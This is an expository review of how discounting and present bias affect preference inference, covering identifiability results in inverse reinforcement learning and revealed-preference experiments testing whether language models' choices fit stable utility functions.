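Free access to credit also hides time preferences. Suppose two households with logarithmic utility each earn 3 units in each of two periods and can borrow or save at zero interest. One has δ = 1 and consumes 3 units each period, while the other has δ = 1/2 and consumes 4 and then 2. At these consumption levels, both value an extra unit now as much as an extra unit later, so they give the same answers in the experiment.

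Dean and Sautmann found that the Malian households had some access to credit and savings, but not enough to absorb shocks. The households chose more impatiently after adverse events and when they had less in savings, and more patiently after a rise in income. They were also more impatient in weeks when they spent more, mainly on emergencies, food and other necessities. Dean and Sautmann conclude that one person's reversal is not, in general, evidence of time inconsistency. In their model, even average choices reveal underlying time preferences only if households can't borrow or save at all.

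Strack and Taubinsky's solution is to measure preferences against something so far in the future that people are unlikely to learn anything about it between the two choices. In an experiment on effort, for example, people could make two choices, a week apart, between working now and working in a year's time. News about the present would still affect individual answers, but an experimenter could average out these effects.

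Even then, a reversal may come from mistaken beliefs instead of changing preferences, because Strack and Taubinsky's definition of time consistency requires people to know how likely each situation is. Someone who always expects next week to be quieter than it is will keep revising their plans even without present bias. Matthew Gibson and co-authors tested for this by telling people about their own past choices, because optimistic and present-biased people should respond differently to that information. The results ruled out present bias as the only cause of the inconsistency and were consistent with optimism.

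## What inverse reinforcement learning can recover when discounting is not exponential

An experimenter can ask people about their plans, but a researcher using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually has only a record of the situations an agent met and the actions it took. Some researchers use IRL to make a machine imitate a skilled demonstrator, and for them a wrong reward function is harmless if it leads to the right actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) mainly addresses the other use of IRL, finding out what the agent wants.

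One of the most common behavioural models in IRL is Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that the agent makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability

P(a | s) = exp(αQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(αQ(s, b)),

where the sum runs over every available action b. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a and then acting optimally. The parameter α measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. (Many IRL papers call it β, but it has nothing to do with present bias.) If one of two actions is worth 0.5 more than the other, the agent takes it 62% of the time when α = 1 and 99% of the time when α = 10. The log-odds of choosing one action over another are α times the difference in their values, much as in the discrete choice models that economists use.

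### What a randomising agent reveals

Theorems about this model generally assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy, meaning the probability of every action in every state. On-path data from an agent that always takes its best action don't show the whole policy, because such an agent never enters some states. For example, the sophisticated agent never buys a gym membership, so the observer never sees what it would do as a member. If it chose by the Boltzmann formula with α = 1, it would buy a membership on 27% of its visits, and the observer would see what it did as a member.

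An agent that takes every action with positive probability in every state eventually visits every state it can reach. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that an observer can then learn the policy by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state. If the task ends after a few steps, the observer needs records of many runs.

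An agent may take a long time to try every action. With α = 1, it chooses an action worth 10 less than the alternative about once in 22,000 tries. The full policy includes what the agent would do in rarely visited states, but not the plans that a naive agent made and dropped.

### Potential shaping for naive and sophisticated agents

Skalse and Abate extend the Boltzmann model to agents with any discount function by changing how the agent calculates Q, the value of each action. The Boltzmann-naive and Boltzmann-sophisticated agents value an action by what they expect to do after it. The Boltzmann-resolute agent's values also depend on how much time has passed, because it discounts everything from the start of the task.

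For the naive and sophisticated models, they prove that two reward functions lead to the same policy, and so can't be told apart by an observer, if and only if switching from one to the other changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount. The amount can differ from state to state. Boltzmann probabilities depend only on differences between the values of actions, so adding 5 to the value of every action in a state doesn't change the probability of choosing each one.

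Under exponential discounting, this kind of change has a simple formula, which researchers call potential shaping:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

R₁ and R₂ are the two reward functions, s′ is the next state, and the potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Suppose γ is 1/2 and one state has a potential of 10, while all others have 0. Entering that state then adds 5 to the reward, and leaving it one step later subtracts 10. The agent gives the later loss half the weight, so the two cancel out.

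With hyperbolic discounting, the gain and the loss cancel only when the agent is about to enter the state. One step earlier, an agent with weights 1/(1 + t) gives the gain of 5 a weight of 1/2 and the loss of 10 a weight of 1/3, so together they are worth 2.5 − 3.33 = −0.83. The observer may have to adjust the earlier rewards as well to leave behaviour unchanged. Skalse and Abate show that, for naive and sophisticated agents in tasks of limited length, this can always be done by working backwards from the final states, but there is no simple formula for the result.

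### The same behaviour with opposite best choices

Suppose an agent can accept an option with a reward of −1 now and 3 on the next step, or decline it and get 0. The agent weights rewards on the next step by 1/2, as a hyperbolic discounter with weights 1/(1 + t) does, so it values the option at −1 + 3/2 = 0.5. If the rewards were 4 and −7 instead, the value would be 4 − 7/2, which is also 0.5.

| Reward now | Reward next step | Value to the agent | How often it accepts (α = 1) | Value with γ = 0.9 |
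|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 0.5 | 62% | 1.7 |
| 4 | −7 | 0.5 | 62% | −2.3 |

The observer can't tell these cases apart, even after watching forever and knowing exactly how the agent discounts. The ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting the agent's behaviour in the same situation, but someone who wants to help a person with a self-control problem might want to know what that person would choose if they gave more weight to the future. With γ = 0.9, it is best to accept the option in the first row but decline the one in the second.

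Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises for all three Boltzmann models in any task of limited length where the agent's actions affect its chance of reaching some state from which the task continues. For any true reward function, another reward function produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting with rate γ, as long as γ differs from the weight the agent gives to the next step.

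If the two weights on the next step are equal, the difference can show up later. An agent with weights 1/(1 + t) and an exponential discounter with γ = 1/2 both weight the next step by 1/2, but they weight the step after it by 1/3 and 1/4. Suppose each agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and 6 in two steps. The hyperbolic agent values the later reward at 2, so it prefers to wait by a margin of 1. Its margin is the same if the rewards are 4 now and 15 in two steps. The exponential discounter waits in the first case, where it values the later reward at 1.5, but not in the second, where it values the later reward at 3.75. Skalse and Abate use a task of this kind to prove that if two discount functions differ anywhere within the longest possible run, some environment will expose the difference.

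These theorems show that a misleading reward function exists, not that an IRL program will return it. A program that penalised large rewards would fit the 62% acceptance rate with rewards of 0.4 now and 0.2 at the next step, and would recommend accepting. That is right if the true rewards are −1 and 3, but wrong if they are 4 and −7. An observer who could see that accepting gives an immediate reward of −1 could infer that the later reward is 3.

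### When free rewards fit any policy

Rejecting a behavioural model is harder still if the rewards are free. Cao and colleagues study an exponential discounter that also gets a bonus for keeping its choices random, which leads to probabilities of the Boltzmann form. They prove that, as in economists' discrete choice models, any discount factor can explain any policy that gives every action some chance. The observer can pick any number v(s) for the value of each state and calculate the reward

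f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where π(a | s) is the observed probability of the action, λ is the size of the bonus for randomness and E is the average over possible next states. With ten states and three actions there are 30 rewards to find, but the policy contains only 20 independent probabilities. The ten numbers that the observer picked make up the difference.

For naive and sophisticated agents too, an observer can work backwards from the end of the task and choose rewards that give every action the value needed to match its observed probability. For example, a Boltzmann-naive agent at the gym with α = 1 buys a membership on 73% of its visits, and exercises on 27% of the occasions when it has bought one. A sophisticated agent would do the same if buying were worth +1 instead of −1, and so would an exponential discounter with γ = 0.5. In this setting, behaviour recorded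 in a single environment cannot refute any of the three models.

A record of choices can refute the naive, sophisticated and exponential models if the agent behaves differently in the same state depending on when it arrives. One of Skalse and Abate's examples offers a choice between a reward of 2 now and 3 on the next step. A resolute hyperbolic agent, which always discounts from the start of the task, takes the 2 if it starts at this choice, because 3/2 is less than 2. If it reaches the choice two steps into the task, it waits for the 3, because 3/4 is more than 2/3. The other three models predict the same choice, or the same choice probabilities, both times.

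The resolute model can't fit every pattern of choices either. Its values depend on time but its rewards don't, which is why Skalse and Abate have no exact result for it. For example, if a resolute agent with weights 1/(1 + t) can face the same choice at the start, after one step or after two, its log-odds on the third occasion must equal those on the second minus a sixth of those on the first, whatever the rewards are. Any other pattern refutes the model. But an observer who treats each arrival time as a separate state, and so lets rewards depend on time, can't use any of these tests.

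Restricting the rewards in other ways can make one environment informative. Cao and colleagues derive the exact condition under which rewards that depend only on the state, not on the action, can explain a policy. Suppose two rooms each have a door to the kitchen and a door to the garden. If the rewards depend only on where the agent is, it should choose the kitchen over the garden with the same odds from both rooms. Such rewards therefore can't explain an agent that goes to the kitchen 80% of the time from one room and 50% from the other.

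The observer can't learn anything about discounting from that contradiction, because naive and sophisticated agents would also have the same odds in both rooms. If the agent passes the test, the observer still can't tell how it discounts, because any discount function that gives some weight to the next step again lets the observer work backwards to a reward for each room that fits.

Cao and colleagues also consider tasks with a known end and rewards that stay the same over time. Here too, an arbitrary policy may be impossible to explain, because the immediate rewards inferred from choices near the end must also explain the earlier choices. Economists similarly use the last period to separate present bias from ordinary discounting.

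*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a model in econometrics as a set of restrictions that data can show to be false, and a model in reinforcement learning as a simulator. A behavioural model whose rewards are unconstrained can simulate an agent well and still impose no restrictions on its policy.

### Watching the agent in several environments

An observer who knows none of the rewards can still narrow them down by assuming that they are the same in two environments. Cao and colleagues prove that one policy from each environment is then usually enough to identify the rewards or refute the model. The environments can differ in the effects of actions or in the discount factor. If they differ in the right way, at most one reward function fits both policies, up to a constant added to every reward. If none fits, the model is refuted.

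*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses potential shaping to explain when two environments are enough to identify the reward. Identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second would change the rewards in exactly the same way. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for two or three environments, including two that differ only in the discount factor.

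These theorems are about exponential discounting, but the idea also works for the hyperbolic agent that accepted an option 62% of the time. Suppose the observer can delay the second reward, and waiting itself brings no reward. The table shows how often three agents would accept the option, with α = 1.

| Delay before the second reward | Weights 1/(1 + t), rewards −1 and 3 | Weights 1/(1 + t), rewards 4 and −7 | Weights (1/2)ᵗ, rewards −0.5 and 2 |
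|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 2 steps | 50% | 84% | 50% |
| 3 steps | 44% | 90% | 44% |
| 10 steps | 33% | 97% | 38% |

Suppose an agent can accept or refuse an immediate reward followed by a second reward one, two or three periods later, and its probability of accepting is the standard logistic function of their total discounted value. If an observer knows that the agent discounts hyperbolically, multiplying a reward t periods away by 1/(1 + t), acceptance rates at two delays are enough to find both rewards. For example, if the agent accepts 62% of the time when the delay is one period and 50% when it is two, the immediate reward must be −1 and the later one 3. But an observer who doesn't know how the agent discounts can't reject exponential discounting even with data from all three delays, because an immediate reward of −0.5 and a later reward of 2, with a discount factor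 of γ = 1/2 per period, predict the same acceptance rates.

An observer can distinguish the two agents at a delay of ten steps. The first three acceptance rates force γ to be 1/2, and an exponential discounter with that γ would accept 38% of the time instead of 33%. Adding a constant reward for each step of waiting wouldn't make the exponential model fit, though rewards that varied from step to step could. The test has much less power at a delay of four steps, where the two agents accept 40.1% and 40.7% of the time and an observer would need tens of thousands of choices to see the difference.

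Cao and colleagues warn that two environments may identify the rewards in theory but be so similar that small errors in the estimated policies lead to large errors in the inferred rewards.

### Separating goals from irrationality

So far the observer has chosen among a few behavioural models. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an agent that could be irrational in any way. They describe the agent by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

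Any reward function can explain any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward and always produce that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three such explanations that would fit a person perfectly:

- the person wants nothing, and their planner produces their actual behaviour anyway;
- the person gets a reward for doing whatever they do at each moment, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward;
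- the person is punished for doing whatever they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

An assistant that knew nothing more could do great harm by trying to help. Whatever it did, some possible reward function would make its loss at least half the worst loss any policy could cause.

The true explanation cannot be much simpler than these. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Running a planner on a reward produces the policy they explain, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three absurd explanations needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so all three are close to the simplest possible.

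A sensible explanation probably needs more detail, because it has to specify how biased the person is in each situation, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate and why it affects what they will pay for wine less. Armstrong and Mindermann support this claim with examples of people and cultures that disagree about what counts as rational. They present it as a conjecture because proving it would require a formal definition of "sensible", which would probably already solve the problem.

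Their point about opposite goals doesn't depend on the conjecture. If a planner and a reward function explain a policy, so do the reversed planner and the reversed reward. Someone who pursues a goal competently behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and gets everything wrong, and reversing both adds almost nothing to the length of the program. The result depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could give the true explanation a very short program. Their argument assumes a language in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs.

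Observing an agent in more environments doesn't help if the planner can be anything, because it could be wrong in a different way in each one. Cao and colleagues avoid this by fixing the planner and assuming the rewards stay the same across them. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about what people want or how rational they are "normative assumptions", and argue that observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

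Looking inside the agent could provide another kind of evidence. In one example, a poker player with a strong hand calls a bet. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. These opposite goals lead to the same action, but a copy of her decision algorithm would show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from his behaviour. This works only if the observer knows what the algorithm's variables represent.

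### Inferring preferences and biases together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) restricts the planner to three types: agents that don't discount, naive hyperbolic discounters and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Agents of any type may also have false beliefs and make random mistakes. The program starts with equal weight on all parameter values within a range, then uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases best explain the agent's actions.

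In one of their examples, an agent takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up eating doughnuts. Another branch of the shop was closer to where it started, so it walked further than it needed to for doughnuts. The program infers that the agent either makes very frequent random mistakes or is naive. If it is naive, it must prefer the café to the doughnuts, or it wouldn't have set out for the café, but not by enough to resist the temptation. A second agent takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop, as a sophisticated agent would.

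The program can infer a preference for the option that the agent chooses less often. After two trips that end at the doughnut shop and one that ends at the café, it gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. That is only slightly better than even, but it rises if the program's prior gives less weight to frequent mistakes. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as a mistake.

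The agent's route is informative because Evans and colleagues assume that only the restaurants bring reward. If the agent could also enjoy the walk, that would be enough to explain its detour.

Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to judge explanations of the two routes. These people had already seen the agent take efficient routes to the café. They rated giving in to temptation highest as an explanation of the first route, and avoiding temptation highest for the second. This supports the claim that the program reasons as people do. But if Armstrong and Mindermann are right that people rely on shared assumptions, the agreement shows only that similar assumptions are built into the program, not that those assumptions are true.

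### Learning the planner from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of choosing it from a list. They trained a neural network to predict an agent's policy from a map and a reward function, then searched for the rewards that best explained the agent's behaviour on new maps. To avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that the agent plans the same way on similar maps. They also assumed either that the observer knows the rewards for some maps or that the agent is close to optimal.

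The agents were simulations in mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had rewards. For each method, Shah and colleagues worked out the best policy for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward it obtained:

| Method | Noisy naive agent | Noisy sophisticated agent | Average over 12 types of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 52.8% | 51.5% | 67.0% |
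| Assume the agent is Boltzmann-rational | 77.3% | 74.5% | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from maps with known rewards | 98.5% | 98.8% | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 75.8% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Learning the agent's planner and rewards together, without assuming that the agent was nearly optimal, failed almost completely, as expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Starting from an optimal planner helped on average, but for the two noisy hyperbolic agents it did about as well as assuming Boltzmann rationality. These agents' goals could be inferred almost perfectly only when their rewards in some tasks were already known. A researcher can set such rewards for a simulated agent, but for people they would have to come from prior beliefs about what people want in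 those tasks, which is another normative assumption.

The neural network also introduced errors. When the agent was optimal and the program used an exact model of it, the inferred rewards led to 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, researchers would need a middle ground between learning biases from data and using what they already know about them.

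### How much a wrong discount rate matters

Behavioural models are always somewhat wrong, so the size of the resulting errors matters. Skalse and Abate (2022) call a model robust to a particular mistake if the inferred reward function is always equivalent to the true one despite the mistake. In the stricter of their two versions of this definition, reward functions are equivalent only if they rank all policies in the same order. The definition covers only mistakes that the data can never expose, because it requires that the assumed model could have produced any policy the real agent might follow. They find that none of the standard behavioural models is robust to a wrong discount rate.

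A small error in the assumed discount weight can reverse an observer's advice when large rewards nearly cancel over time. Suppose an option gives a reward of 890.5 now and −1,000 on the next step. An agent that weights the next step by 0.89 values the option at 0.5 and, with α = 1, accepts it 62% of the time. An observer who assumes a weight of 0.90 fits this behaviour perfectly and concludes that accepting is the better choice. But at that weight, the true rewards make the option worth −9.5.

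Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a similar general conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, that very mild errors in a behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. These results show what can happen, but not how often real tasks contain rewards that offset each other so closely.

The mazes in Shah and colleagues' study had no such structure, and assuming the wrong kind of discounting did little damage by itself. An exact planner that assumed an optimal agent still obtained 96.1% of the maximum reward after watching a naive hyperbolic agent, and 96.7% after watching a sophisticated one. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works well whenever the agent eventually reaches the best square, because the observer then only has to go there and stay. When the hyperbolic agents also made random mistakes,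 the same planner obtained only about 48%.

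## Revealed-preference experiments on language models

Researchers studying a language model can set the prices it faces, repeat a question thousands of times and change one phrase between runs, whereas economists studying a household must work with the prices it happened to face. Since 2023, researchers have used this control to test whether a stable utility function fits a model's choices. Some also argue that a good fit shows that the model has values.

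### Dividing 100 points

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo 100 points to divide between two commodities at stated exchange rates. The pair was either two risky assets, payments today and in one month, payments to the model and to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Each run consisted of 25 decisions with randomly set rates, and there were 100 runs for each pair. Between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs for each pair satisfied the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

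Chen and colleagues used the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) to measure how badly the other runs failed. The index works like Gauthier's efficiency levels for households. A chosen bundle counts as preferred to another only if the other would have cost at most a fraction e of the money spent. The CCEI is the largest e at which no contradiction remains, so choices that satisfy GARP score 1.

The shopper who spent 10 a week on apples and bread could have bought each week's basket for 8 at the other week's prices. With e below 0.8, neither purchase reveals a preference and the contradiction disappears, so the CCEI is 0.8. If the shopper had instead bought 3.5 apples and 3 loaves in the second week, that basket would have cost 9.5 at the first week's prices. The index would then be 0.95, because removing one of the two conflicting preferences is enough to resolve the contradiction. The index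 does not reflect the other gap, which is still 20%. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, distinguishes between the budget adjustments that would remove every cycle and the rule that condenses those adjustments into one number.

| Commodities | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
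| Today and in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self and stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The model's average CCEI was at least 0.997 for every pair, higher than the average for people who made the same decisions. The test had high power against random choice, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. More goods and budgets would give a chooser more opportunities to violate it. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) uses data from an experiment with three goods and 50 budgets, in which only 20 of 154 people satisfied GARP and the average CCEI was 0.870.

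A simple rule could also have produced the model's high scores. Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function for each pair of commodities, and the four functions were almost the same, with a weight on the first commodity between 0.50 and 0.51 and a curvature parameter between 0.47 and 0.52. A chooser who divided the points in proportion to the two exchange rates would have a value of 0.5 for both and would satisfy GARP perfectly. If a point bought three units of one commodity or one of the other, this chooser would spend 75 points on the first and 25 on the second, which maximises √x + √y. The split would be the same whether the commodities were meat and tomatoes or payments on different dates. The estimates don't prove that GPT-3.5 followed this rule, but the estimates for human subjects varied far more from one pair to another.

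Rewording the prices lowered the model's scores. In the main experiment, the prompt stated each price as "1 point = X units". When Chen and colleagues wrote "Y points = 1 unit" instead, the average CCEI for sharing with a stranger fell to 0.698, even though the budgets were the same. The model now tended to allocate slightly more to a commodity, rather than less, when its price rose. Having the model choose from a list of 11 options on the budget line also lowered its scores. People's scores fell too, but by less. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have defaulted to patterns common in its training text, such as splitting equally when the price wording was unfamiliar, or choosing all or nothing when it saw a list.

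### What a pass shows

Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality* why such tests appeal to people who evaluate AI systems. Evaluators don't need to know the right answer to any question, because the test only compares the model's answers with each other. The GARP test is also exact, by Afriat's theorem, so if the model's choices pass, no further check of those choices could rule out a stable utility function.

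Andrews proposes similar checks for beliefs. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that it will rain tomorrow and a 50% probability that it won't. Someone could use those probabilities to price two bets, one on each outcome, that each pay 0.50 if they win. If the model bought both, the seller would collect 0.55 and pay out 0.50 whether or not it rained. The guaranteed profit of 0.05 measures how incoherent the two answers are. A third check tests whether one set of beliefs and one utility function can together explain a model's investments, but Andrews knew of no study that had applied such a test to language models.

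If a model passes the test under one prompt, some stable utility function fits the choices it made under that prompt, but the function may not fit its choices under another. Suppose one wording leads a model to buy the shopper's first basket and another leads it to buy the second. Each choice satisfies GARP on its own, but the two together violate it. Andrews therefore recommends describing each problem in several ways and testing all the answers together.

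It is less clear how to test a model that has been given a role. A model told to act as a retired teacher and then as a young trader arguably ought to choose differently, so Andrews would test consistency only within a role. Models can be inconsistent even within one role. Andrews reports that Wen, in *Economic rationality under specialization* (2025), found much lower GARP compliance when the prompt gave the model a specialist persona, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert. In *The moral mind(s) of large language models* (2024), Seror extended GARP tests to moral choices and found that the results varied between models.

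Andrews also suggests using the size of the violations as a penalty in training, but warns that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and goals. For example, a model that consistently preferred more suffering to less would satisfy the axioms.

### Reading preferences from a model's scores

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities with the same formula that Boltzmann rationality uses for actions. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that if a model must answer "A" or "B", its scores can serve as the utilities in an economist's logit model. For open-weight models, whose internal computations anyone can inspect, they read the scores directly. For other models, they mostly estimated the probabilities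 from repeated answers.

Calling the scores for a single menu utilities only renames them, since any two scores could be called utilities. A researcher needs to compare menus to test the model's preferences. Buchanan and Foster offered twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, describing each portfolio by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. None of the models reasoned before answering.

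Averaged over both orders of presentation, every model's choices favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk in every test. Their preferences rarely formed cycles. Eleven of the twelve models ranked portfolios consistently in at least 95.7% of the three-way comparisons that could reveal a cycle, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 85.7%.

The models did much worse when something irrelevant changed. When offered two identical portfolios, nine of the twelve gave one label more than 95% of the probability on average. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others changed the odds between those two, which it should not have done. Buchanan and Foster score this on a scale where 1 means no change and 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change in the odds. Scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92, and five models scored below 0.5.

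Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of portfolios is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not, and that this instability affects its choices only when it is close to indifferent. The instability is a bigger problem for inverse reinforcement learning, because under the Boltzmann model the inferred size of a reward depends on the odds that the agent chooses it. If an agent accepts an option 62% of the time, the option's inferred value is 0.5 when α = 1. If an irrelevant extra option tripled the odds, the agent would accept 83% of the time and the inferred value would be 1.6.

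All twelve models were averse to risk, but their estimated risk aversion varied almost fourfold. The utility function fitted to Ministral 3 (8B) ranks a portfolio with an 8% return and a 15% standard deviation above one with a 12% return and a 35% standard deviation, while the function fitted to Qwen 3 (8B) ranks them the other way round. Someone who lets a model invest without saying how much risk to take could therefore end up with a different portfolio depending on the model.

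To check their method, Buchanan and Foster also trained copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two levels of risk aversion, 0.0001 and 0.0045. They then estimated levels of 0.000087 and 0.00456 from choices that the models had not seen in training. Training also nearly eliminated the bias between identical portfolios, but the more risk-averse copy became more sensitive to the irrelevant third option, and its score fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

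### Money now or money later

In one of their experiments, on time preferences, Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function to GPT-3.5 that gave a payment today a weight of 0.504 and a payment in one month a weight of 0.496. The ratio of the later weight to the earlier one is about 0.98. For a quasi-hyperbolic discounter this ratio is βδ, so a single pair of dates can't separate β from δ.

Other studies use more delays. *LLM economicus?* (2024) covered sums up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, and reported that every model tested discounted the future more steeply than people do. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) always offered the smaller payment today. For most models, including several that reason before answering, the fitted willingness to wait did not vary with the delay and the extra money as discounting would predict, so a discount rate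 estimated from their answers would mean little.

The prompt can also change how patient a model appears. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models at which of eight questions they would switch from a sooner payment to a later one. They then told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. The implied discount factor could range only from 0.62 to 0.95, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini shifted by nearly that full range. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. The two most responsive models also chose more patiently when prompted to act as a finance minister and less patiently when given a disaster scenario.

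In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models a choice between $1,000 now and another sum after one to 60 months, to find the sum that made each model indifferent between the two. A hyperbolic discount curve closely fitted GPT-4o's answers. As models got larger, the hyperbolic curve fitted better and the exponential curve fitted worse, although this analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

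Discount weights that fit a hyperbola perfectly would not show that a model's preferences change over time. Suppose a model values money in proportion to the amount, and treats $1,000 now as equal to $1,500 in one year or $2,000 in two. Its discount weights are then 1, 2/3 and 1/2, which lie on a hyperbola. Today, the model prefers $2,100 in two years, which it values at $1,050, to $1,500 in one year, which it values at $1,000.

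A year later, a model whose discount weights depend on the delay will value the $2,100 at $1,400 and take the $1,500. A model whose discount weights are tied to calendar dates, like those of Strotz's champagne drinker, gives the same answers today but will still wait for the $2,100.

A researcher could learn more by also offering the same choice with both payments delayed by the same amount, as Dean and Sautmann did in Mali. For example, the model could choose between $1,000 today and $1,100 in a month, and then between $1,000 in 12 months and $1,100 in 13. A present-biased model might take the earlier payment only in the first case.

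To test time consistency, the researcher would also have to repeat the question when the first payment fell due. With a model, this could mean saving the conversation, adding only that a year had passed, and offering the choice again. The researcher would then control what the model learned between the two choices, whereas Strack and Taubinsky found it hard to rule out that people had learned something new. None of these studies reports comparing the same trade-off at two starting dates, or lets the model revise an earlier choice. They measure how patient a model's answers are under a given prompt, not whether it would keep to a plan.

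### Whether coherent choices reveal values

The discounting experiment is a small part of *Utility Engineering*, whose main claim is that large language models have value systems of their own. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, presenting each pair in both orders, and fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness in each comparison.

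"Utility Engineering" argues that if models merely repeated opinions from their training data, we would have no reason to expect consistent answers to separate questions. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with the 25% expected from random choices. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices.

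The absence of cycles is weak evidence by itself, because a model that always picked the longer description would also produce no cycles. Other results are harder to explain by such a rule. In larger models, the utility of a gamble tended to be close to the average utility of its possible outcomes, even when the probabilities were not given. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average over individual candidates. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activations.

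Another test used open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities carry over to a different kind of question, but the models were only answering questions and might behave differently in multi-step tasks.

Some of the inferred values are disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny this preference when asked directly. They conclude that many comparisons can uncover values that a direct question would miss. But the mismatch could also mean that the model's answers depend on how the question is asked, as they did when Chen and colleagues reworded their prices.

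In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that real values should extend to new cases in a predictable way. They took outcomes from the same set and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. After screening, they kept 100 of these ladders and compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. If it chooses the fourth version over an unrelated outcome 50% of the time and the fifth version over the same outcome 48% of the time, it fails for that comparison.

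Across 16 model configurations, the choices followed the right order in only 59.5% of cases on average. The models could distinguish better versions from worse ones, picking the more desirable of two versions from the same ladder 97.3% of the time. Coherence did not consistently increase with model size. The small Llama 3.1 (8B) scored 60.0%, while GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% with reasoning and 41.3% without it. Reasoning usually raised the score, but it lowered GLM-4.5-Hybrid's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

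The measure is strict because, with 20 trials per comparison, a single reversed answer can turn a pass into a fail. A model that is almost indifferent between two outcomes may therefore fail because of noise. Most failures were small departures from a rising trend. The measure can also be too generous, because a model passes if it chooses every version equally often. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but its choices responded reliably to the improvements in only 58% of cases, the lowest share of any configuration.

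The two sets of results are compatible. A random pair from 500 outcomes usually contains two very different ones, and a model can rank those consistently while still responding erratically to small improvements in one of them. The failures were also more common on some subjects. Without reasoning, the models averaged 68% on outcomes about life and species but 38% on personal freedom and 40% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements in their training data. If so, a utility function fitted to all of a model's answers could describe its priorities fairly well on subjects where people mostly agree, but poorly where they don't.

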